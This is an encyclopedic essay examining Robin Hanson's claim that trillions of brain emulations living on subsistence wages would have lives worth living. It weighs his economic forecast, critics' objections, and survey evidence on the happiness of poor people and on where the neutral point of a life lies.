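# "Poor Folks Do Smile": Robin Hanson's case that subsistence-level em lives are worth living

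## Hanson's argument and the economy of brain emulations behind it

"Poor Folks Do Smile" is a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He expects that people will one day copy human brains as software, that the copies will multiply into the trillions, and that competition among them will push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. Readers kept asking why this prospect did not horrify him. He answered that poor people's lives usually hold plenty of joy, so a future full of poor workers need not be bad.

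Hanson's answer is short and relies on an economic forecast he had worked out years earlier in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay for the futurist magazine Extropy. Much of the later dispute is about details of that forecast, especially what it would mean for software to be poor.

### What an em is

An em (short for brain emulation; in 1994 Hanson called it an "upload") is software that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, scientists would first have to learn what states the brain's small units can be in, whether these are synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and how the units change each other's states. They would then take a particular brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. They wouldn't need to know how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compares this to moving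 a program onto a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in.

The em would then answer a question or argue over a contract much as the original person would. This does not settle whether it would feel anything. In 1994 Hanson observed only that an em must act as if it feels, and that many people would therefore believe it does.

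Ems could also run at very different speeds. Assuming extremely small mechanical computers that nobody has built, Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running some 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. Billions of such ems could live in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. The figures are speculative, but they give an idea of what an em would have to pay for. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of staying alive and able to work, which for an em is mainly the cost of hardware, power and cooling.

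The scenario assumes that emulation arrives before human-level AI, and Hanson wrote that the era of ems would end once such AI became available at competitive hardware costs. As of December 2026, the order seems to be reversed. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI systems built without copying one already do a good deal of skilled work.

### How copying drives down pay

Economists call an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, when population grows faster than output until wages fall to near subsistence. Humanity has avoided that condition for the last few centuries because wealth has grown faster than population. Children take many years to raise and train, and couples in rich countries choose to have few of them. A copied em needs no upbringing or schooling and can work at once, so the em population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware, if someone pays for it.

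Hanson considers whether ems would agree to be copied. He imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, meaning better than never having existed. The copy can earn a lawyer's wages, so her decision depends on whether those wages, plus interest on any wealth the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, the copy can even start in debt, with a lender paying for the hardware and the copy repaying the loan from its earnings. The original would be more willing to be copied if she wanted company and less willing if she disliked extra competition, but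 in either case she would agree at some expected income.

Most ems might refuse such offers, but wages would still fall if a few accepted and those few were too numerous to collude to keep their pay high. They would keep copying themselves as long as the wage exceeded their minimum. Pay in the trade would therefore fall to roughly the lowest wage that any capable em would accept, and copies of that em would come to fill much of the trade.

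To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose contract lawyers earn 100,000 a year and running an em costs 10,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware. Two equally able em lawyers are willing to be copied. The first needs 15,000 a year for life to be worth living, with 10,000 to keep running and 5,000 for everything else. At the current wage, each copy of her would earn 85,000 more than that minimum, so lenders are happy to finance copies. The new lawyers bid the wage down to 15,000, where she stops copying. The second lawyer needs only 10,500, so he keeps copying until the wage falls to that level. By then her copies can no longer earn what they require, and they leave the trade, as most human lawyers did long before. Pay has fallen by almost nine tenths, and the remaining lawyers earn only 500 a year more than they cost to run.

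Hanson expects total wealth to rise while pay per head falls, as the example can show. If cheap legal work increases the number of lawyers from 1,000 to 20,000, the wage bill rises from 100 million to 210 million. Running the ems costs 200 million of that, which leaves 10 million for the 20,000 lawyers to share. Most of the gain goes to clients and to whoever owns or financed the machines.

In 1994 Hanson advised ordinary people to own assets, because their wages would fall along with those of the ems. Programmers' wages would fall sooner than janitors', because early ems would lack good bodies. But people who held shares in a broad range of assets, including firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still grow richer. To help people without such assets, he preferred taxing ems and their copies to banning them. He conceded in a note that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax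 the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Hanson names two limits at which copying could stop. It reaches a "values" limit when no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the prevailing wage; the rival's 10,500 is a limit of this kind. It reaches a subsistence limit when ems cannot live on less, because spending less would reduce their output, and so their pay, below even the lower cost of living. In the example, this happens at about 10,000. Hanson thought that few people alive today would work on such terms, but that copying would favour those who would.

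The ems' welfare depends heavily on which of these limits applies. At a values limit, the last copy is made at an income where the em itself considers life only just worth having. At a subsistence limit, the em might gladly have lived on less if that were possible, and it may like its life very much. Wages in the two cases can differ by only a few hundred a year while the quality of the ems' lives differs greatly. So the forecast of near-subsistence pay does not settle whether those lives would be good.

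Hanson discussed the ems' welfare in only a couple of sentences of the Extropy essay. He wrote that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the ems' point of view, because by copying themselves they show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a copy starts out with the memories and tastes of the em who chose to make it. It is less persuasive if the original misjudged the life she was choosing, or if someone else made the choice. Hanson himself worried about the second case, warning that pirates who stole one copy of an em might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves.

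### The claim about poor lives

"Poor Folks Do Smile" argues instead from the lives of poor humans. Hanson restates its point in a later post, *Lift Up Your Eyes*, saying that poor lives usually contain "plenty of joy and satisfaction, even if less than in rich lives", and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. In his view, the typical poor life is clearly above the threshold for a life worth living. That is a stronger claim than the copying argument could support, since an em at its minimum acceptable wage may be exactly at that threshold.

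Hanson had noticed that for many readers "such abstract words ring hollow", and he suggested that they needed to see such lives for themselves. He recommended *Lift Up*, an 82-minute documentary in which Haitians grieve for their dead and also play, smile and tell stories, though he had not yet seen it. The film would be weak evidence, because its makers hoped to show American viewers a Haiti beyond the poverty and violence of the news, and five days of filming with that aim will capture many smiles. Hanson also appended some survey figures on happy nations, which are better evidence but have their own problems. He seems to think that his horrified readers have mostly failed to picture what poor lives are like, and that a better picture would calm them. But some of his critics can picture such lives well and object for other reasons.

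### Wealth as a passing exception

In "This is the Dream Time", an essay of 28 September 2009 that the online collection *Our Motives* reprints, Hanson argues that our biological descendants would also fall to subsistence incomes, only more slowly than ems. Income per person has been rising because income has grown faster than population. If income doubled every century, a million years of growth would multiply it by about 10 to the power 3,000, but our galaxy has only about 10 to the power 70 atoms. Income growth must therefore slow a great deal. Population growth need not slow as much, because some groups keep having large families while others shrink. Hanson's favourite example is the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families, by his account, averaged nine children for a century. Unless some strong central power prevents it, such groups eventually grow faster than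 the economy, and income per person drops to near subsistence.

"Even so, they will be basically happy in such a world," Hanson writes of these descendants. He gives no evidence for this in that essay, apparently relying on his claim about poor lives to support it. The essay also treats subsistence as the normal human condition. Our distant ancestors lived near subsistence for ages, he argues, and our distant descendants will do so again. The rich present is a short "dreamtime" between them, in which wealth lets people hold strange beliefs and have small families. Anyone who thinks a subsistence life is not worth living must then think the same of most lives in human history. Many readers will find that hard to accept, though accepting it involves no contradiction, and those who reject it may still hope that the future will be better than the past.

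In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), written almost fifteen years after the essay, Hanson still describes both ancestors and descendants as living with "incomes closer to subsistence". He admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return to such conditions might be. This matters to his argument because people who are used to being poor may be content when people who have just become poor are not.

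Hanson's forecast was part of a series of posts on long-run growth that included *Limits to growth*, published on 22 September (Hanson 2009). Within days, his fellow economist Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2009). Caplan agreed with the forecast for flesh-and-blood people but thought the word "subsistence" misleading. He argued that subsistence would mean children had become so expensive that the average person could support only two. Entertainment, art and science might be cheap and excellent, and anyone willing to forgo a child could have "a massive bundle of fun stuff instead". Parents who disliked the trend could have fewer children and leave them more capital. Their descendants would be outnumbered but would not have to die out.

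Only part of this comfort applies to ems. An em with savings could decline to copy itself and live well on the proceeds, as Hanson said in 1994. But an em that starts with nothing, or in debt, must live on its wage, which falls because other ems copy themselves, even if it does not. On the invented figures, it has 500 a year to spend on fun. It is hard to say how much fun that would buy. Hanson thought that virtual surroundings for leisure could be whatever ems wanted, as long as they were not too expensive to run.

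Another reply, the blog post *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), questioned the Darwinian step in the argument. Genes for large families may spread, but if culture keeps changing faster than genes do, it can keep offsetting their effect. This seems a fair objection for humans, and it makes Hanson's confidence about the next million years look excessive. The objection is weaker for ems. Hanson argued in 1994 that culture has less room to change a copy, because the copy inherits its original's values.

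In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, listed six ways the world might avoid a Malthusian outcome. A world government might control population. Defensive technology might let nations, or even families, limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out. Countries might find that power depends on the right mix of people and machines, and stop adding people. Growth might have no limit. Ideas might spread by drawing resources away from child-rearing, or war, disease and other disasters might keep numbers down. Hanson replied in the comments that he was offering best estimates, not near-certainties, and that they mostly concerned median income, not average income. He said strong defences could keep the median high in countries that limited births, but not in the world as a whole. He answered the point about machines by telling Dai to learn more growth theory,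 which is not a rebuttal. When a commenter suggested that people might go on spending heavily to impress one another, he agreed that a subsistence life would include some of this, but not 99 per cent of spending. Dai objected to the emphasis on the median, since one individual could hold half the world's income while the rest lived at subsistence, and a forecast about the median would not show this. Of the six, political control looks the most plausible for ems, because copying depends on factories, loans and law. Hanson thought in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay matters.

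### The argument as premises

Hanson does not lay his case out formally, but it can be put as follows:

1. Most poor people's lives are worth living.
2. Ems on subsistence wages would be poor in a similar way, or a milder one.
3. Adding such lives to the world is good, or at least not dreadful.
4. So a future of very many poor ems is not a dystopia.

Dai's objections do not undermine any of this, because Hanson argues only that if poor ems come to exist, their world need not be horrible. Critics who still think it would be horrible have to deny one of the three premises.

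Those who deny that poor people's lives are worth living either distrust what poor people report about their own happiness or think that a life must go better than many poor lives do to be worth living. They can accept that poor people smile, since a person can smile often and still have a life in which the bad outweighs the good. Hanson's title, taken literally, does not rule this out.

The second premise attracts the widest range of critics. Its "milder" half is somewhat plausible, since ems don't need food and can keep backups in case of accidents. But the comparison fails entirely if ems feel nothing, and it weakens if competition leaves them with minds unlike ours. Caplan returned to the subject at Econlib (2016) when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book-length account of the em world. He complained that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind while tacitly assuming an extreme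 version of the view that ems are "just as human as you or me". As evidence, Caplan pointed to how little Hanson writes in the book about the biological humans who would be alive at the same time. "Poor Folks Do Smile" makes the same assumption when it uses evidence about Haitians to draw conclusions about ems.

A critic can grant both of these premises and still reject the third. Caplan remarked in 2009 that Hanson, as far as he understood him, cares about total welfare rather than welfare per head, and so would deny being a "doom-sayer". Someone who judges a society by its average welfare will see a steep decline, even if many modestly good lives add up to a large total. The word "most" in the first premise also leaves room for a great many bad lives at this scale. If one em in a hundred had a life not worth living, a population of two trillion would contain twenty billion of them. Even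 a reader who accepts every premise can conclude only that this future is not a dystopia. It might still be much worse than a future with fewer, richer people, and regret over that loss may be part of what Hanson's readers were calling horror.

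## What the reported happiness of the poor shows

Hanson's first premise, that most poor people's lives are worth living, is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask poor people about their lives. Hanson offered little evidence for it beyond the documentary about Haiti, but in a note added to *Lift Up Your Eyes* he listed the world's five happiest nations as Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. He also wrote that people who describe themselves as very or quite happy far outnumber the rest, in poor nations as well as rich ones.

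The list supports Hanson's case less than it seems to, because three of the five places on it are bad guides to life near subsistence. Mexico and Puerto Rico are not especially poor by world standards, and neither was Venezuela at the time. The second claim is more useful because it covers poor nations in general and counts people instead of ranking countries. But it doesn't show whether someone who answers "quite happy" has a good life or only a cheerful disposition.

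The economist Scott Sumner took up the Mexican figure in *Nonsense on stilts* (2011). He defined utility as whatever people try to maximise and argued that it may have nothing to do with happiness. He imagined a country, "Lanmindia", where land mines have blown off many people's legs. If people recover their usual mood after losing a limb, as some happiness researchers claim, Lanmindia could be as happy as America, but its people would still leave in large numbers. His real example was a family of Mexican farm workers in California. They had crossed a desert at night, bandits had robbed them and border agents had jailed them, and the work was agonising. Two of them told a reporter, after some hesitation, that they would come again. Sumner concluded that Mexico has very low utility and is "full of very happy people". He suggested that happiness is something like personality and utility something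 like living conditions.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks high reported happiness shows that poverty does little harm, but it is weaker against Hanson. The migrants showed that they preferred California to Mexico, not that they would have preferred not existing to living in Mexico, and only the second comparison bears on whether a life is worth living. And if a sunny temperament makes a hard life pleasant, the life is still pleasant. Sumner's point would be stronger against Hanson if temperament affected only what people tell interviewers and not how they feel. Sumner also conceded that richer countries tend to be happier. He suspected that happy people build better governments, but admitted that his theory fails for developing countries and that he had no idea why.

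### People with very little money

Banerjee and Duflo (2007), in *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, used household surveys from 13 countries to describe people living on less than about a dollar a day, adjusted for local prices. Their fullest evidence on health comes from Udaipur, a poor district in Rajasthan, India. Only 57 per cent of the extremely poor there said their household had enough to eat all year. In 37 per cent of these households, the adults had gone a whole day without a meal in the past year. Among poor adults, 65 per cent of the men were underweight and 55 per cent of both sexes were anaemic. About 12 per cent had experienced anxiety lasting a month or more that interfered with sleeping, working or eating.

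Yet their reported happiness was "not particularly low". Banerjee and Duflo remark that the poor do not generally complain about their health, or about life. This could support Hanson, or it could mean that people who have only known hardship stop mentioning it. Temperament can't fully explain the answers, though, because people in households that had cut meals were markedly less happy, so the answers do seem to depend on how life is going.

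*It's Bliss In Belgachia*, in Outlook India, includes a researcher's account of nearly 200 interviews with sex workers and pavement-dwellers in Calcutta. They scored around the middle of the happiness measures, neither happy nor unhappy, which was better than the researcher had expected. Hundreds of homeless Americans the researcher had also interviewed scored extremely low, although they had better access to food, shelter and health services. So destitution can be much worse in a rich country than in a poor one, perhaps because it isolates people more. But the Calcutta scores are still some way short of the "plenty of joy" that Hanson describes.

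The evidence most favourable to Hanson comes from villages that use little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2,966 face-to-face interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries. The people interviewed were farmers, herders, fishers and foragers, many of them Indigenous, and only 64 per cent of households had received any cash during the study period. Asked how satisfied they were with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average answer of 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, about as high as the richest countries. The highest average was 8.6, in the western highlands of Guatemala.

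The low end of the range matters more for Hanson's case. The lowest average was 5.1, among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, whose shop-bought possessions were worth about $4 per person. At six sites, all in Africa, people's possessions were worth less than $50 per person, and the average across those sites was about 5.6, well below the study's overall figure. Still, wealth didn't reliably predict satisfaction. The Mongolians of China's Ordos Desert had more possessions per person than anyone else in the study but averaged only 5.3. Household wealth alone accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, while household wealth and village together accounted for 35 per cent. Something about particular communities, mostly other than their average wealth, makes people satisfied or dissatisfied.

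These villagers may also be less poor than their cash income suggests, because they grow, catch or gather much of what they use. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study of 33 similar communities in which wages and business brought in about $505 per adult a year. Adding the value of crops, livestock and forest products raised the total to $1,852. Someone who lives on a subsistence wage and buys everything has no such non-cash income.

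*Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, reports more modest life satisfaction, only slightly above neutral. People who answered positively often could not or did not explain their answer in detail, hence the title.

The most striking figure comes from the Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) asked 145 Hadza in nine camps and 156 people in a Polish town four questions about happiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Hadza averaged 5.83, far above the Poles and above published averages for 12 other populations, which ranged from 4.02 in a Russian city to 5.68 in Mexico. The researchers found their Hadza participants through one another, which is practical in scattered camps but does not give a random sample. Statistical checks also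 suggested that two of the four questions worked somewhat differently in the two groups.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that life before farming was probably no paradise, discussed the result in *Hunter-gatherer happiness*. He thought the paper well done but doubted that the finding would hold up, because it came from one study of one society. He suspected that much of the gap came from how the Hadza understood the questions or their own role as participants. He also thought 5.83 out of 7 suspiciously high. This last doubt is a little circular, because it assumes that hunter-gatherers are not very happy, which is the point at issue. His other doubts seem reasonable for any single survey of this kind. The village study by Galbraith and colleagues only partly resolves them, since most of the people it covered farm, herd or fish.

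All these figures record people's happiness at a single moment. The anthropologist Michael Gurven and his colleagues studied how happiness changes with age among more than 9,000 people in small-scale and forest communities across more than 20 low-income countries. In rich countries, happiness tends to dip in middle age and then recover, but Nautilus' *Does Life's Happiness Have a Shape?* reports that Gurven's team rarely found this pattern. Well-being mostly stayed flat or fell between the ages of 45 and 70. Age explained less than 5 per cent of the variation among the forest communities, and illness and crop failure mattered more. People's happiness also depended heavily on whether they could still be useful to others. A subsistence life may therefore go well while a person can work and badly afterwards, and an average across all adults would hide this.

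### Richer people are still more satisfied

National surveys support Hanson's case less. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries using the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. As Galbraith and colleagues note, in the 2022 edition no country with income per head below $4,500 averaged above 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. The 2026 ranking shows much the same pattern. According to Fox 29's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026), Afghanistan came last, preceded by Sierra Leone, Malawi and Zimbabwe, while Luxembourg and Switzerland were in the top ten.

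Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. An extra $1,000 therefore raises a poor person's satisfaction much more than a rich person's. The size of the effect varies from study to study. If the coefficient on log income is 0.5, doubling someone's income adds about a third of a point on the 0-to-10 scale, and cutting it by 90% subtracts a little over one point. That would be a real loss, but most people who start at 7 would still be well above the middle of the scale. The formula is unreliable very near the bottom, where a further cut means hunger.

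*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) uses newer data from the Global Flourishing Study, a 2023 survey of 22 countries. There too, people with higher household incomes rated their lives better in most countries, but unemployment lowered ratings far more than doubling income raised them. Marriage and, in most countries, regular exercise also went with much higher ratings. This fits the village studies fairly well. Income matters, but a poor person with work and company can be more satisfied than a richer person without them.

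Galbraith and colleagues found a similar slope in the villages they studied, where people in wealthier sites and households tended to be more satisfied. But the villagers' answers were much higher at any given income than Gallup's figures would predict. Part of the gap may come from Gallup's question. A ladder that runs up to the best possible life prompts people to think about wealth and status, and a poor farmer who knows how the rich live may choose a low rung while being fairly content. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, which measures satisfaction instead, national averages had no significant relation to log income.

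### Where a life stops being worth living

Judging from these scores whether a life is worth living requires knowing the neutral point, which Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* defines as the level at which existing and not existing are equal in value for a person. In a poor population that averages 4 out of 10, the average life is worth living if the neutral point is 2 but worse than not existing if it is 5. Hanson and his critics could therefore agree on every survey result and still disagree about the first premise.

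*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects the attempts to find this point by asking people, with all the answers converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the researchers asked about | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| The step on the ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
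| Trading length of life against quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which being alive is preferable to being dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
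| The least acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The simple average is 2.82, but it mixes answers to different questions. People compared life with death or non-existence to give the six lower figures, while the 5.30 is where people said satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction. Someone can be dissatisfied with life and still very glad to have it. The lower figures, especially 2.54, are more relevant to Hanson's case because his test is whether a life is better than never having existed.

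The lowest estimate comes from the only survey in poor countries, in which seventy respondents in Ghana and Kenya put the threshold almost at the bottom of the ladder. The sample is small, but the result is suggestive. Critics can reply that "worse than dying" is a very demanding test, because people who fear death or have children to support may want to go on living even if their lives contain more misery than pleasure.

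Dupret and Plant think that where the neutral point lies depends on what well-being is. If well-being is feeling happy, a neutral life is one in which a person is on average neither happy nor unhappy, which would be 5 on a happiness scale. If it is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to set the threshold for themselves, and most seem to set it low. The two views may be compatible, since people might believe that someone who rates their life at 2 would feel about neutral from day to day. No choice is comfortable, though, because a neutral point of 5 implies that living longer would be bad for a great many people now alive, and a neutral point of 0 implies that no life, however agonising, could be bad.

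With a threshold near 2.5, nearly all the group averages in the village studies pass easily. With a threshold of 5, the poorest villages barely pass and many poor countries fail. The spread within a group also matters, because Hanson's claim is about most lives, not the average life. The Bassari of Senegal averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If their answers followed a bell curve, about 7 per cent of them would fall below 2 and about 46 per cent below 5. Most would still be above either level, though only a slim majority would be above 5.

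Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries how much poverty they would accept in exchange for a longer life. The typical respondent would accept no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year. Suppose the extra year would be comfortable, and give it a value of 1. If a poor year is worth 0.5, replacing a comfortable year with a poor one loses 0.5, so two poor years cancel the gain. If a poor year is worth nothing, one is enough to cancel it. An upper limit of two therefore means that these people value a poor year at no more than half a comfortable one, but it doesn't show whether they value it above zero. Most of them were presumably imagining poverty, which Hanson thinks people do badly.

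### Who answers, and how they read the scale

The margins in this argument are small compared with the errors in the surveys. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* finds that people in African countries scored 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's on the same question about life satisfaction. In Bangladesh, average satisfaction in the World Values Survey was 3.1 points above the average on Gallup's ladder. Differences this large can move a country from one side of a plausible neutral point to the other.

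Individual answers are even odder. In the Global Flourishing Study, the same people answered both the ladder and satisfaction questions. Among Tanzanians who put themselves at 0 on the ladder, the most common satisfaction score was also 0, but nearly half as many people chose 10 as chose 0. In Egypt, the most common satisfaction score was 10 at every step of the ladder. Some people may be answering almost at random, or using only the top, middle and bottom of the scale. The links between life circumstances and answers held up much better than the averages did, so the surveys are more reliable for learning what makes lives better than for learning how good lives are, which is what Hanson needs to know.

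Galbraith and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in the villages they studied and found no general tendency to pick the top, middle and bottom scores. Average scores were about the same at sites where interviewers used a drawn line to explain the scale as at other sites. These checks are reassuring, but they cannot show that a 7 in a Fijian village means the same as a 7 in Denmark.

Surveys also leave out people who have died. Researchers interview adults, or at least people old enough to answer, and in poor societies many children die before that age. Before modern medicine, perhaps half did. A child who dies of diarrhoea at two may have had a life not worth living, but survey averages don't include it. Old people are scarce as well. Banerjee and Duflo found only 0.2 to 0.3 people over 51 for each person aged 21 to 50, against about 0.6 in the United States, and they thought higher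 mortality was a plausible reason. If illness makes people miserable before it kills them, survivors' answers will overstate how happy whole lives are.

### Today's poor and a Malthusian economy

Even a perfect survey of today's poor might not describe people in a Malthusian economy. The essayist gwern raised this issue in *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a village of 21,000 Satmar Hasidic Jews north-west of New York City. Families there are very large, the median age is under 12, and the population had been doubling in little more than a decade. About 70 per cent of residents lived below the federal poverty line, and income per head was $4,494, the lowest of any comparable place in the country. But there was little visible misery, and the village administrator said there was no need for programmes against drugs or juvenile delinquency. Gwern summarised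 Hanson's view that the many poor lives of the future would be happy, then asked whether these villagers were unhappy.

Several commenters thought the village was useless as a test. Residents do much of their work unpaid, within families or for standing in the community, so the income figures understate how well they live. Public money pays for food, medical care and housing. Residents also don't compete through spending in many of the ways middle-class Americans do, and may not miss what they don't buy. One commenter said that using the village to learn about poverty was as uninformative as studying begging through the member of a billionaires' country club who lives most like a beggar.

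In reply, gwern conceded that a growing population is by definition not in a Malthusian equilibrium, but argued that subsistence need not mean near-starvation. Following the economist David Ricardo, gwern defined a subsistence wage as whatever people consider enough to raise a family on, which can be well above what keeps them alive. Another commenter answered that such a standard would not last, because the people with the lowest standards would have the most children. Hanson expects wages to fall by essentially this mechanism, so he can hardly appeal to Ricardo's more comfortable version of subsistence. On the whole, the critics made the stronger arguments, and gwern offered no survey of how the villagers felt.

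Even people on a dollar a day may have more slack than a true Malthusian population. Banerjee and Duflo estimate that a typical poor family in Udaipur could spend up to 30 per cent more on food if it gave up alcohol, tobacco and festivals. The median household among the extremely poor spent a tenth of its yearly budget on festivals alone. Festivals such as weddings give people a reason to be happy, and hard competition might remove them. On the other hand, gwern cited the economic historian Gregory Clark in the same discussion, who holds that some African countries are poorer per head now than they were thousands of years ago because modern medicine keeps people alive on less. If so, today's poor may consume less than many people in past Malthusian societies did, while losing fewer of their children.

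A later commenter offered the Ik of northern Uganda as an example of real subsistence. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter had written that drought and new borders reduced the Ik to searching for food individually, and that one sibling might starve while another was well fed. That description goes back to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Ik in the 1960s and published *The Mountain People* in 1972. More recent fieldwork contradicts it as an account of Ik culture. In 2020 the anthropologist Cathryn Townsend and her colleagues reported that Ik players in sharing games gave away about as much as people elsewhere, and that Ik beliefs encourage helping those in need. Turnbull had arrived during a severe famine, and the Ik shared again once they had food.

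The Ik are therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that poor people can live well in ordinary years. But a population with no reserves will go hungry whenever a harvest fails, and Turnbull may have described life in such years fairly accurately. How good a Malthusian life is overall would then depend heavily on how often harvests fail, which a survey taken in a good year cannot measure.

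## Whether emulations would live as well as poor humans do

Hanson's second premise is that ems on subsistence wages would be poor in the way that poor humans are, or in a milder way. The argument for the milder way is that many of the miseries of poverty come from having a body. Ems don't eat, for example, so a failed harvest could not starve them. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in his review at Econlib, Hanson writes that poor ems would spend much of their time working but could escape hunger, exhaustion, pain, illness, dirt, heavy labour and sudden death. He adds that automation would make most of their jobs at least modestly challenging, and that they could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement of indefinite length once they could no longer compete.

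Hanson adds that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor, as most ems would be. This fits the finding that destitute people in Calcutta were happier than homeless Americans. The em world would also have rich people, though. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, describes the biological humans in Hanson's scenario as an aristocracy who could spend on one cheeseburger what would keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. But these humans would live far from the em cities and think far more slowly than ems, so ems might seldom compare themselves with them.

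Hanson made much the same case before the book appeared, in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had suggested that artificial minds might be much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them. Hanson answered that most humans who ever lived were poor, and that the typical poor person did not live like a slave. A reader objected that poor people must often do work they hate for someone else, and Hanson replied that most poor people in history had no employer. That is true of peasants, but an em that owes money on its hardware has no land to live off instead of working for others.

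Other readers doubted that comfort would add much. One argued that freedom from cold and hunger is a fixed benefit and that luxurious surroundings give only so much pleasure. Another thought that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who cared only about the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract, but saw no reason they couldn't be luxurious. He is probably right about that, since virtual scenery is cheap. But removing the bad parts of a life does not make the rest good, and ems would spend most of their time working.

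### Work, rest and retirement

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his reply to Caplan's review, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He concludes that people can work far more than we do and still be recognisably human. The figure is weaker evidence about whether they liked it, and workers did cut their hours once they were richer.

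Ems would still take breaks, because rest would increase their output. According to the research Hanson uses in the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. An em that worked for an hour would lose 6 per cent and need six minutes to recover, so roughly a tenth of the working day would go to rest.

Longer leisure is more of a problem, and Hanson's solution is to copy ems. As Alexander describes it, an em takes a holiday every day and each morning makes a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and works cheerfully, but 99.9 per cent of the ems are at work at any moment.

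If a researcher asked these copies how satisfied they were with their lives, they would remember years of leisure and might well answer 9 out of 10. But the em and its copies live through a thousand days of work for each day of rest. Their well-being looks very high if it means their own judgement of their lives, but if it means how they feel from moment to moment, it depends almost entirely on whether the working day is pleasant, and the happy memories matter little.

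Ems could fund retirement in similar ways. Thousands of copies can pool their savings, choose one at random to retire on them, and let the rest end. Alternatively, a retired em can run slowly. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. Invested at 1 per cent, its savings earn 10 cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of normal speed. The em can live on this indefinitely, but it experiences only about a week every twenty years. Since Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two of ordinary time, the em would experience less than a day of it. Hanson could reply that savers would earn far more than 1 per cent in the economy he assumes, which doubles every month. Even so, a long retirement for the typical worker seems to require either very high returns or most copies giving up their share.

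### What competition selects for

Hanson expects firms to copy only a small number of people, and he thinks the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Alexander reports that most ems without leisure would come from people who like working hard and wouldn't miss leisure. He concedes that a world where everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day is hard to argue with on utilitarian grounds. If selection favoured people who love their work, ems could be happier than most poor humans.

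But competition rewards high output and low wages, and it rewards love of work only when that leads to them. In the earlier example, one em lawyer copies himself until pay falls to 10,500, just above his running costs of 10,000. He might accept so little because he enjoys drafting contracts and wants nothing else. He might be miserable but dread ceasing to exist. Or he might not care what happens to his copies, and a reader pointed out in *Superintelligence 18* that one could probably find such people already. If he does the same work for the same pay in each case, firms have no reason to prefer the happy version.

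Ems who would rather not exist on 10,500 drop out, so after many rounds of copying, nearly all the ems that remain will, if asked, say they want to go on. Their answer will be poor evidence that their lives are good, because competition will have removed nearly everyone who would have said "no".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem in a LessWrong post, "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads". An upload can love life in the sense of wanting to keep it and still be unhappy. Humans sometimes live this way too, going on for their children's sake, out of fear of death, or in the hope of something better. In most people, the wish to live and the enjoyment of living go together fairly well. Competition among ems could weaken this link, because it favours the wish to live directly but favours enjoyment only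 when it improves the work.

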